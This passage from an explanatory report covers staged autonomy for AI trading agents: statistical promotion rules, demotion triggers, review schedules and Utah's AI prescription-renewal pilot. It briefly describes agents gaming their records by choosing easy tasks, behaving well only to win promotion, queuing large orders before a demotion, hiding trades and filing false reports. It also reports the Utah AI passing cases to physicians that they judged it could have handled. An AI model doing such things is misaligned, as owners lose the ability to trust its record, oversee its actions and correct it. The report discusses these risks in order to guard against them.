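
Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even at 64%, the agent's error rate would be about 6%, still above the ceiling.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. A reviewer who catches every order with an extra zero may still miss a purchase that repeats one from the day before. The best source is probably the agent's corrected and blocked orders, with the dates and prices changed. Planting should continue as the agent improves, because a reviewer who sees one real error in a hundred orders has little reason to stay alert.

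H2O Asset Management initially let its AI system make explicit trade suggestions, then removed the suggestions after noticing that portfolio managers deferred too heavily to the model. Thompson reports this in Hedgeweek, citing the firm's technology chief, Timothee Consigny.

The managers were still responsible for every trade, so the arrangement resembled L1. If they had accepted every suggestion, the model's correction rate would have been zero, and it would have come close to qualifying for more autonomy because nobody was challenging it. Thompson gives no figures for how often the managers followed the model or whether its suggestions made money, so the case shows that professionals can become over-reliant, but not how common or costly this is.

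H2O responded by changing how it uses AI. Hedgeweek's *H2O AM launches Generative Global Macro fund supported by AI tools* describes two tools that support the managers of a new fund. One scans outside research for dominant themes and blind spots, and the other looks for cognitive biases in the firm's own meetings. Neither produces trading signals or allocates the fund's money. Other firms also worry about relying too much on AI. In October 2026, Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned against "cognitive surrender", according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

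An owner who wants an agent to trade can't adopt H2O's solution, but could ask the reviewer to write down what they would do on a random tenth of the agent's orders before seeing its proposals. If the reviewer often disagrees with the agent on these orders but almost never corrects the others, the approvals are worth very little as evidence.

### A score that rises slowly and falls fast

The second rule doesn't rely on a reviewer's corrections. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested what they call the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. At regular intervals, it reduces the agent's condition to a readiness score:

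g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

Here T is trust in the agent, S is the stability of its operation and R is the risk of the current situation, each between 0 and 1. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights without fitting them to data, and they leave it to others to measure the three inputs. For a trading agent, T could come from the share of orders that pass the checking software, S from how steadily the agent trades, and R from market volatility. If T and S are both 0.8 and R is 0.2, the score is 0.40 + 0.24 − 0.04, or 0.60.

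The score corresponds to one of six levels:

| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 3 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.80 or above | 5 |

The owner has to decide what each level permits, for example a cap of $10,000 at level 1 and $50,000 at level 3.

An agent starts at the level that matches its score. To rise one level, it needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. Level 2's band ends at 0.50, so an agent there needs three consecutive scores of 0.55 or more, and a score of 0.54 restarts the count.

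A single reading is enough to demote an agent. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous reading, the agent drops immediately to the level that matches the new score. For example, an agent at level 3 whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.30 drops to level 1.

Promotion to level 5, the top level, requires a score of 0.85, but an agent with perfect trust and stability in a riskless situation scores only 0.80. If an owner copied these numbers, no agent could reach the top level.

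Adding the signals together also lets a good result on one offset a bad result on another. If a serious breach lowers T from 0.80 to 0.65, the score falls by only 0.075, which isn't enough to trigger a cut. A jump in market risk from 0.20 to 0.75 lowers the score by 0.11 and triggers a cut, even if the agent has behaved perfectly. Reducing a cap in a dangerous market is sensible, but a serious breach should matter at least as much. As with the correction rate, the owner needs a separate trigger for serious breaches.

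Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 simulated traces, each a sequence of 100 readings of trust, stability and risk. Conditions were stable at first, worsened suddenly at reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. For comparison, they ran a symmetric rule, which needs three consecutive readings to promote or demote an agent.

In all 100 traces, the policy cut the agent's level as soon as conditions worsened. The symmetric rule took two readings longer in 98 traces and never cut the level in the other two. Once recovery began, the first promotion came after an average of 10.7 readings under the policy and 17.1 under the symmetric rule.

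The policy's earlier promotions must come from traces in which it had made deeper cuts, so they don't necessarily mean a quicker recovery. Both rules use the same test for promotion, and the required score is lower at lower levels, so an agent can pass earlier only if it starts from a lower level. In the recovery phase, 55.5% of the policy's promotions came before trust had recovered (T below 0.60), against 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

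### A slow decline

The policy compares each reading only with the one before, so it can miss a total decline of any size if the steps are small enough. In this example, an agent at level 3 loses 0.09 at every reading. The last column shows the policy with an added floor, a rule that demotes the agent to the level matching its score whenever that score is more than 0.03 below its current band.

| Reading | Score | Level matching the score | Level under the policy | Level with a floor |
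|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without the floor, the agent keeps its level 3 cap with a score of 0.15, even though a new agent with that score would start at level 0. Another agent whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.49 in one step would lose a level, despite having a much higher score than the first.

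Shihab and colleagues found the same failure when they spread the simulated deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 readings. They counted how many times, in the 20 readings before recovery began, the agent was at a higher level than its score supported.

| How conditions worsened | Level never changes | Symmetric rule | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 19.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Over 5 readings | 19.1 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
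| Over 10 readings | 17.9 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

The policy was by far the best when conditions worsened suddenly. When they worsened gradually, it did about as well as leaving the agent's level alone. It cut the level in only 4 of the 100 traces when the decline took 5 readings, and in none when the decline took 10 or 20.

This is a serious flaw for trading because an agent can easily get worse gradually. Its strategy may slowly stop fitting the market, its memory may fill with outdated instructions, or a developer may make a series of small changes of the kind ESMA warns about.

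Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the immediate cut with a fallback based on the level of the score, but they have not tested the combination. The floor in the example is a simple version of such a fallback. Its margin prevents an agent whose score hovers around 0.50 from changing level at every reading. The owner could also measure the fall from the agent's highest score since its last review, much as drawdown measures losses from the account's peak. In the example, that fall reaches 0.18 by the third reading, past the 0.10 trigger.

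These simulations used randomly generated readings and no AI agent, and the levels didn't correspond to any actual permissions. The results are good evidence of how the rule responds once the score falls, but they can't show whether the score would fall when a real trading agent starts to misbehave. That depends on how well the owner measures T, S and R.

### How other schemes handle promotion

An agent's limits may need to change even if its track record doesn't. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November, distinguishes between evidence that is genuine and evidence that applies to current conditions. Test results from a calm market are still genuine during a crash, but they no longer support the same limits.

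The paper's prototype applied this to a trading agent with a simulated broker. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the agent's earlier evaluation hadn't covered, the software only let the agent propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which a human had to approve. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the original limit.

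Restoring the limit automatically seems reasonable here, since the agent had done nothing wrong and the old evidence applied again. After a breach, the approach in *The Digital Apprentice* is better, because the agent has to build a new record and a person has to authorize its return.

In another test, the prototype applied two owners' policies to the same evidence after the same change in conditions. The cautious policy allowed no live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The policies differed only in how much risk the owner would take, which a promotion rule cannot decide for the owner.

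The prototype also dealt with orders that were already on their way when a limit changed. Each change in the agent's limits creates a new version number, and every order carries the number in force when the software approved it. In the test, the software rejected an order with an outdated number before it reached the broker. Without this check, an agent could queue several large orders just before a demotion and still have them executed afterwards. The tests covered cutting and restoring limits, but not raising them in stages as an agent builds a track record.

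Larsen and Moghaddam are most specific about who may change an agent's level. Only a person can raise it, simple rule-based software may lower it after a severe failure, and the agent cannot edit the setting that records its level. They don't specify how ordinary results should move an agent up or down, and their proposal is untested. They also consider their wider design unsuited to algorithmic trading, which needs fast responses and strictly structured data. That objection seems less relevant to the system of levels, which could work for an agent that decides once an hour.

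Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) covers agents that delegate tasks to other agents as well as those that work for people. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest capping transaction value and requiring oversight for agents that are trusted little, and giving more freedom to those with strong reputations. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They would also withdraw permissions automatically if an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. The reputation trigger could miss a slow decline, just as the readiness score does.

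*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy, but neither it nor *Intelligent AI Delegation* sets numerical thresholds for promotion. The evidence behind written promotion rules comes from simulations, software tests and one small pilot, none of which promoted an agent that was trading real money.

### From skills to trading limits

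For a trading agent, a skill can be a combination of an instrument and a strategy. The owner in the opening example could divide the $50,000 limit like this:

| Instrument and strategy | Supervision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds, monthly rebalancing | Agent trades alone, and the owner checks one order in ten | $25,000 |
| Large companies, momentum | Owner approves each order | $15,000 |
| Large companies, trades around earnings reports | Owner approves each order | $10,000 |
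| Small companies, any strategy | Simulated orders only | $0 |
| Options, any strategy | No access | $0 |

A promotion then changes one row. A thousand clean orders in index funds don't bring the agent any closer to trading options, which removes most of the benefit of building a record on easy tasks. An agent can still pick easy cases within a row, for instance by trading momentum only on calm days, so the reviewer should check that the record includes volatile days and orders close to the limit.

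Keeping a separate record for each strategy, as well as each instrument, is worth the extra work. In the DXAP fleet, most liquidations came from one combination of strategy and trading frequency, which a single record for the instrument would have hidden.

Dividing the record too finely leaves little evidence in each row. If an agent places 250 orders a quarter across five rows, each row has about 50, enough for one window in the earlier example. With 25 rows, each has about ten, and a single correction makes the correction rate 10%. It seems best to start with a few broad rows and split one only when the possible losses or the skills required clearly differ within it.

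The owner also needs to keep the overall $50,000 cap when raising the limit on a row. Otherwise, three promotions of $25,000 each would add $75,000 to the amount at risk, and index funds and large-company shares tend to fall together.

Some errors should affect only one row. If the agent misreads the date of an earnings report, the owner learns something about how it handles earnings trades but little about how it handles index funds. A false report to the owner or a repeated attempt to trade a forbidden instrument is evidence about the whole agent and should lower its limits in every row.

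The owner should decide in advance what happens if a cut leaves the agent over its new limit. Suppose the agent holds $14,000 of momentum shares when the limit on those shares falls to $5,000. Selling $9,000 of shares at once could bring a poor price, particularly if the same fall in the market has triggered cuts for many other agents. The software could instead block new purchases, allow sales, and alert the owner, who would decide how quickly to reduce the position. If the software also rejects orders approved under old limits, it would need a fast way to approve sales again. Otherwise, a demotion could block the orders that reduce the risk.

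## A worked promotion decision: how much clean trading, reviewed how often

Published promotion rules leave the owner to choose most of the numbers. The agent in the opening example is being considered for an increase in its limit from $50,000 to $250,000. For illustration, assume that it sends 200 orders a day, it has traded for 63 days on unchanged software, and nobody has found a breach. A breach in this example is an order or report that took effect and broke a limit, an instruction or the law. Orders that the software blocked are discussed later.

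### The rule of three

Suppose the agent commits a breach on a fraction p of its orders, and each order is independent of the rest. The chance that n orders in a row are clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so the run lets the owner rule out large values of p. At the usual 95% confidence, the owner rules out every p for which a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves

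(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications.

After 15 clean days the agent has sent 3,000 orders, so the bound is 3/3,000, or one order in 1,000. After 63 days it has sent 12,600, and the bound is about one order in 4,200.

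The bound is the highest rate of bad orders consistent with the record, not the chance that the next order is bad. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the same calculation to the common habit of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, so an agent that gets one action in four wrong could still pass.

### When mistakes come in groups

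The bound of one order in 4,200 is too low if an agent's mistakes tend to fall on the same days. In the extreme case, a day's 200 orders amount to one observation, and the owner should count days instead, as with the fleets of trading agents. The exact upper bound on the share of days with a mistake is then 1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup>, or about 18%, after 15 clean days and 4.6% after 63.

An agent's bad orders probably cluster on certain days, but not so completely that every order on those days is bad. Banks have a similar problem with borrowers, who tend to default together in a recession. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) considers 300 borrowers, none of whom has defaulted. If defaults are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the default rate is 0.99%. With the lowest correlation that the international capital rules assumed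 for companies, it is 2.78%.

Mistakes can also last longer than a day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why software failures cluster. The conditions that cause a failure may persist, or the first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. A false belief in a trading agent's memory is an example of corrupted state. If the agent's mistakes typically last a week, 63 days provide only about 13 independent observations, and the bound is 21% of weeks.

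Salako and Zhao also find that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few, because an unbroken run may mean that the system is reliable or that it has been in one easy situation throughout. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. An owner should have the same doubt about a clean record from a quiet market.

The table gives the number of days an agent needs at 95% confidence, counting each day as independent.

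| Claim about bad days | No bad day so far | One bad day | Two bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 59 days | 93 days | 124 days |
| At most 2% | 149 days | 236 days | 313 days |
| At most 1% | 299 days | 473 days | 628 days |

Showing that at most 1% of days are bad therefore takes 299 clean days, or about 14 months of trading. One bad day makes each wait more than 50% longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern at 90% confidence, where showing a failure rate of at most 5% takes 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two.

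Many promotion rules instead reset the count to zero after a failure. By Taneja and Weber's formula, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 trials on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, while one that fails 0.5% of the time needs only about 69. A reset therefore mainly delays agents near the threshold, which may be what the owner wants, but it also lets them keep trying until they pass.

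### From clean days to a cap

The evidence an agent needs should depend on how much it can lose. Suppose a bad day can cost a share s of the cap C. If a fraction p of days are bad, breaches cost up to p × s × C a day on average. The owner wants this to stay below some amount L. After n clean days p could still be as high as 3/n, so the cap should satisfy

C ≤ L × n / (3s)

With L at $500 a day, the largest caps are:

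| Clean days | A bad day can lose everything (s = 1) | A hard loss limit holds it to 10% (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 30 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 63 | $10,500 | $105,000 |
| 150 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 300 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The agent's record doesn't justify a $250,000 limit by this test. If a bad day could lose everything, the record doesn't justify the present $50,000 limit either, and a $250,000 limit would require 1,500 clean trading days, or about six years.

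The loss limit largely determines how high the cap can go. Rearranged, the formula is s × C ≤ L × n / 3, so 63 clean days support a loss of up to $10,500 on a bad day, whatever the cap. An owner who wanted a $250,000 cap today could have it with a loss limit of 4.2%. If the agent's capital normally moves by about 1% a day, that limit would rarely interrupt ordinary trading.

But s has to be the loss that could happen. If software stops the agent at a 4.2% loss and the shares open 15% lower the next morning, nobody can sell at yesterday's price. To leave room for such jumps, an owner might set the software to stop trading at a 5% loss and still use 0.1 for s. Even 0.1 would be too low for an agent that holds one company's shares through an earnings report.

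If L is $500 a day, the loss over a year would be $126,000, which no sensible owner would accept as a running cost. L is more reasonable as a pessimistic figure, because the owner would cut the cap and stop the losses after the first bad day, provided somebody noticed it.

### What can make the record worth less

If the 63 days were calm, the bound applies only to calm days. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to show that damage occurs in less than 1% of runs. An owner can't wait for a few hundred market crashes, so the cap should fall automatically when the market becomes more volatile than anything in the record.

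The formula also treats p and s as fixed while C grows. In practice both may rise with C, because larger orders move prices and larger positions take longer to sell. Clean days at $50,000 are therefore good evidence about trading at $60,000 but rather poor evidence about trading at $250,000.

Changing the software restarts some or all of the count of clean days. It is harder to allow for an agent or developer that behaves well only to win the promotion. In that case, more clean days at the old cap hardly help, and the owner has to rely on raising the cap in small steps.

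Taneja and Weber point out that if a human reviewer rejected the agent's bad orders, its clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer. The owner learns the failure rate with a reviewer present, but needs to know the rate without one.

The bound also depends on how many of the breaches the owner notices. If the owner detects only half of the bad days, the bound after 63 apparently clean days doubles to about 9%. The planted breaches described earlier as a test of the reviewer give an estimate of the fraction detected.

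Finally, a small daily rate can still add up. The record can't exclude a rate of 4.6%, and at that rate the next 63 days would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of later attempts matters for harmful tasks with several stages. It considers an agent that failed ten tests at each of four stages, and calculates how many attempts the agent could make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%. Those results support at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A trading agent that builds a forbidden position piece by piece, with a memory that lasts overnight, is closer to the second case.

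### Breaches, near misses and tests

A serious breach, such as a hidden trade or a false report, calls for an immediate cut in the agent's limits whatever the rest of the record shows, so it shouldn't be counted in these formulas. A minor breach, such as buying a permitted share ten minutes after an agreed cut-off, can count as one bad day in the table above.

Near misses are more common than breaches, so they provide information sooner. If the software blocked a forbidden order on 10 of the 63 days, the agent tried to break a rule on about one day in six, and only the software prevented a breach. The owner can then have testers send the software 300 forbidden orders. If it blocks them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate at 1% or less. If the agent keeps attempting about one forbidden order every six days, one should get through on at most about 0.2% of days.

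That figure is much better than 4.6%, and the owner can get it in an afternoon. It applies only to rules that software can check, and only if the test orders resemble the agent's real ones. The owner still needs the long wait to assess everything else, such as honest reporting and following the intent of an instruction.

Stress tests can cover conditions missing from the record, such as a 10% fall in an hour. But relying on them means assuming that success rates in the test carry over to deployment, which the tests can't verify. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It seems wise to let a failed stress test block a promotion, but to give a pass much less weight than real trading.

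One clean replay of a difficult morning is weak evidence, because leading models given identical inputs repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time in tests that Ren and colleagues cite. If 59 replays are all clean, the owner can be 95% confident that the agent would commit a breach in at most 5% of such mornings.

### Using what the owner already believed

The rule of three ignores everything the owner knew before the agent started. A Bayesian calculation includes it. The owner begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each breach rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the record. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, which works as if the owner had already seen a bad days and b clean ones. After n more days with r bad ones, the average estimate of the breach rate is

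(a + r) / (a + b + n)

Here are three possible owners after the same 63 clean days.

| Prior belief | Average estimate now | Chance of a bad day in the next 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 1.5% | 50% |
| Similar agents had 1 bad day in 50 (a = 1, b = 49) | 0.9% | 36% |
| Similar agents had 2 bad days in 40 (a = 2, b = 38) | 1.9% | 62% |

With a cap of $250,000 and s at 0.1, that bad day could cost $25,000, half of the agent's present cap. Even under the most favourable of these priors, the chance of such a day within a quarter is more than one in three.

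The owner can include the other evidence in the same formula. Five clean simulated days might count as one clean real day, so 100 simulated days would add 20 to b. Each day with a blocked order might count as a tenth of a bad day. In the first row, ten such days would roughly double the estimate, from 1.5% to 3.1%. These weights are judgment calls, and the owner should write them down before seeing the results.

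The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no breaches. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians consider neutral. After ten clean trials, these put the 95% bound anywhere from almost zero to 24%. An owner who can't justify a full prior may still be able to defend one statement about the failure rate, such as 80% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, gives this example and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with the statement.

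Winkler and colleagues also object to putting a 95% bound into a formula that calls for an average. Their example is a screening test that had given no false positives in about 13,000 newborns when it flagged one author's daughter. Using the 95% bound, 3/13,000, as a cautious false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. This made the danger look smaller than using the average from an informed prior, which gave 5.3%.

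The cap formula uses a bound in the same way, but there the error is on the safe side, because a higher breach rate always lowers the cap. Using the first owner's average of 1.5% instead would still change this decision, since 63 clean days would support a cap of $325,000 and the request would pass. But L would then be a cost the owner expects to pay, and $500 a day is far too high for that. At $100 a day, the same average supports a cap of $65,000.

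### How frequent looks promote bad agents

An owner who checks often enough will eventually catch a bad agent on a good day. Suppose the rule is to promote the agent if at most 5% of its orders need correction, and the owner judges this from a random sample of 50. Two corrections pass and three fail. An agent that needs correction on 10% of its orders, twice the permitted rate, passes one such sample with probability

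0.9<sup>50</sup> + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>49</sup> + 1,225 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9<sup>48</sup> ≈ 11%

With k separate samples, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.888<sup>k</sup>.

| Looks during the quarter | Chance of an undeserved promotion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 3 (monthly) | 30% |
| 13 (weekly) | 79% |
| 63 (daily) | 99.9% |

The problem is the owner's willingness to promote the agent on any single good sample, not daily checking itself. If the owner read 50 orders every day but judged all 3,150 together at the end, this agent would almost never pass.

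Judging the running total at every review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated checking a growing series of fair coin tosses five times, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 16.5% of the time. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) monitored simulated poker results continuously, and 61% of 2,000 players with no real advantage appeared at some point to have one.

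Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, measured this effect for trading rules. They simulated 3,000 market histories in which none of 24 rules had any merit, and repeatedly applied an ordinary 5% test. At least one rule passed in 94.5% of the histories. On real data, the same repeated testing promoted a rule in January 2016 that lost 0.9% a year over the full test period, 2015 to 2026.

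Their remedy treats the evidence as a series of bets. The tester starts with a score of 1 and stakes part of it each day against the claim that the rule is worthless. If the claim is true, the score can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. To cover 24 rules at once, they raised the target to 480. No worthless rule reached it in any of the 3,000 histories.

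The drawback is the long wait. When the researchers gave one rule a real advantage of 14.4% a year before costs, it passed in 70% of histories, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years.

Conduct is easier to test because breaches should be rare. An owner who wants to show that fewer than 5% of days are bad could keep this score:

- Start at 1.
- Multiply by 1.0474 after each clean day.
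- Multiply by 0.1 after a day with a minor breach.
- Consider promotion when the score reaches 20.

The multipliers, 0.995/0.95 for a clean day and 0.005/0.05 for a bad one, compare an agent that has bad days 0.5% of the time with one that has them 5% of the time. A spotless agent's score reaches 20 in 65 days. A single review on a fixed date would require 59 clean days, so daily review adds six days. With one minor breach, the score takes 116 days to reach 20. After 63 clean days, the invented agent's score is about 18.5, so it needs two more clean days.

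The owner must not restart the score at 1 after a breach, because each restart gives a bad agent another chance at promotion. Benhamou and colleagues treat a restart or a changed rule as a new candidate, which uses up part of a fixed lifetime allowance for false promotions.

Separate limits for separate strategies raise the same issue. If each of five rows in a mandate has a 5% risk of an undeserved promotion, the chance of at least one is up to 23% when the rows are independent. Keeping the total risk to 5% requires a 1% limit per row, which raises the requirement from 59 clean days to 90.

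### A review schedule

The owner should decide in advance how much trading, and what variety of it, must take place before each promotion review. The owner might require 63 trading days, including at least ten volatile ones, one season of earnings reports, and 20 days on which the agent used more than 80% of its cap. A calm market would delay the review. None of these conditions depends on how well the agent did, so waiting for them doesn't give a bad agent extra chances.

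The cap formula can also set the distance between reviews. With L at $500 and s at 0.1, a ladder of roughly 50% steps looks like this:

| New cap | Largest loss on a bad day | Clean days needed |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $7,500 | 45 |
| $110,000 | $11,000 | 66 |
| $165,000 | $16,500 | 99 |
| $250,000 | $25,000 | 150 |

If all clean days count equally, the agent could reach $250,000 in 87 more trading days. If only days at the current cap count, because larger orders test the agent in a new way, the last three steps take 315 trading days, or about 15 months. The slower rule seems better for an agent whose orders are large enough to move prices, while the faster rule could be reasonable for an agent trading a big index fund.

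Demotion checks should run continuously, with automatic cuts like those in *The Digital Apprentice*, but they too produce false alarms. A daily check with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a good agent will flag 47% of good agents within a quarter. Automatic cuts are therefore best kept for events that rarely happen by chance, such as a forbidden order reaching the broker or a mismatch between the agent's books and the broker's. For noisier signals, such as a rise in blocked orders, a person can look first. Losses alone are a poor trigger. Ren and colleagues describe attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so reviewing only after a loss would have missed many of them.

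A higher cap should also expire. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a test in which its certification software was fed 340 failures in a row after it had certified a process, and the certificate stayed in force. The software was working as designed, since it certified only that the process had once met the standard. Benhamou and colleagues make authorization lapse after a set time and require fresh evidence to renew it. They also treat a passed test as a request for permission to trade, which other checks can still refuse.

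### The promotion file

Whoever decides should have the whole case on one page, with complete records of a few orders attached. In Ren and colleagues' worked example, such a record has seven fields. Six cover the agent's inputs, its memory, the software version, the authorization, the broker's confirmation and the result of a replay. The seventh, the agent's stated reason, is the only one that relies on the agent's own account.

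The file for the invented agent might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Raise the cap from $50,000 to $250,000 |
| System | Same model, prompt, tools and data feed since day 1; the developer started one agent and no copies |
| Record | 63 trading days and 12,600 orders, from the broker's statements and the checking software's log |
| Variety | 12 volatile days, one earnings season, 24 days above 80% of the cap; no daily market fall above 4% |
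| Breaches | No serious or minor breach found |
| Test of the reviewer | Caught 18 of 20 planted breaches |
| Upper bound on bad days | 4.6%, or about 5.2% allowing for breaches the reviewer missed |
| Near misses | Blocked orders on 10 days; the software stopped all 300 test orders |
| Stress tests and replay | Passed a simulated 10% fall; no breach in 59 replays of the hardest morning |
| Loss on a bad day | Software stops trading at 5%; the calculation assumes 10% |
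| Cap the record supports | About $95,000, with L at $500 a day |
| Decision | Raise the cap to $75,000 and refuse $250,000 |
| Decided by | Named person with no share in the agent's profits |
| Automatic cuts | Return to $50,000 after a minor breach or a daily market fall above 4%; block all new purchases after a serious breach |
| Next review | After 66 clean days at $75,000, if the variety conditions are met |
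| Expiry | The cap returns to $50,000 after 126 trading days unless someone renews it |

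## Staged autonomy outside finance: prescriptions in Utah and driverless cars in California

Utah and California let AI systems earn more freedom in stages in work that can injure people. Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, and California licenses self-driving cars. Both states start with close supervision and gradually loosen it, as an owner might with a trading agent.

### The Utah agreement

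In January 2026, an AI system built by Doctronic began handling prescription renewals for patients in Utah. State law normally allows only licensed clinicians to decide on renewals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the trial. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025.

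The agreement covers 192 medicines, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as several blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The AI checks a national prescription database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

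| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

Phase 2 would be a useful addition to the promotion rules for trading agents. An owner could let the agent trade without approval but read every order the same evening. Orders would no longer wait for a person, and the owner would still learn how often the agent makes mistakes.

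Doctronic's original agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its undated *Frequently Asked Questions* that clinical AI tools ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before supervision is reduced.

The state has also changed when phase 2 can begin. According to the FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office still has to approve the move. Doctronic's founders had already told Fortune (2026) in January that the rule was 250 per category, which may be why accounts of the pilot differ.

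The new rule is a clear improvement. Only five of the 192 medicines belong to the class of blood thinners and related drugs. If patients requested every medicine equally often, the first 250 renewals would include six or seven from that class, which is almost no evidence about how the AI handles them. With 250 error-free renewals in the class, the rule of three would put the error rate at 1.2% or less.

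Even so, a group can mix easy and difficult cases. One of the nine classes in the original list contains both the hay fever tablet cetirizine and the steroid prednisone. If the groups follow those classes, the AI could reach 250 mostly by renewing hay fever tablets.

### Reports, suspension and insurance

Doctronic has to send the Office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report also includes complaints and a random sample of cases. Doctronic must report harm to patients as well, but only harm it learns about. It may not learn about a bad reaction three weeks later if the patient is treated by hospital staff who don't know about the pilot.

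The Office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough. But no error rate automatically suspends the AI, and there is no rule for returning it to an earlier phase, so officials would have to notice a problem and decide what to do.

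The original agreement has no insurance clause either. Doctronic told Fortune that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, found that the company claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

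The Office's FAQ now describes firmer terms. Companies must insure themselves against the AI's errors, or show that they can cover the cost, before they enroll a patient. They also can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. These terms protect patients much more than Robinhood's terms protect a customer whose agent makes a bad trade. It may still be hard to establish who is at fault. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts had not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

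### The first five months

The Office published results in May. Both TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the main percentages. Out of every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
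| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved of the renewal in 97% of cases.

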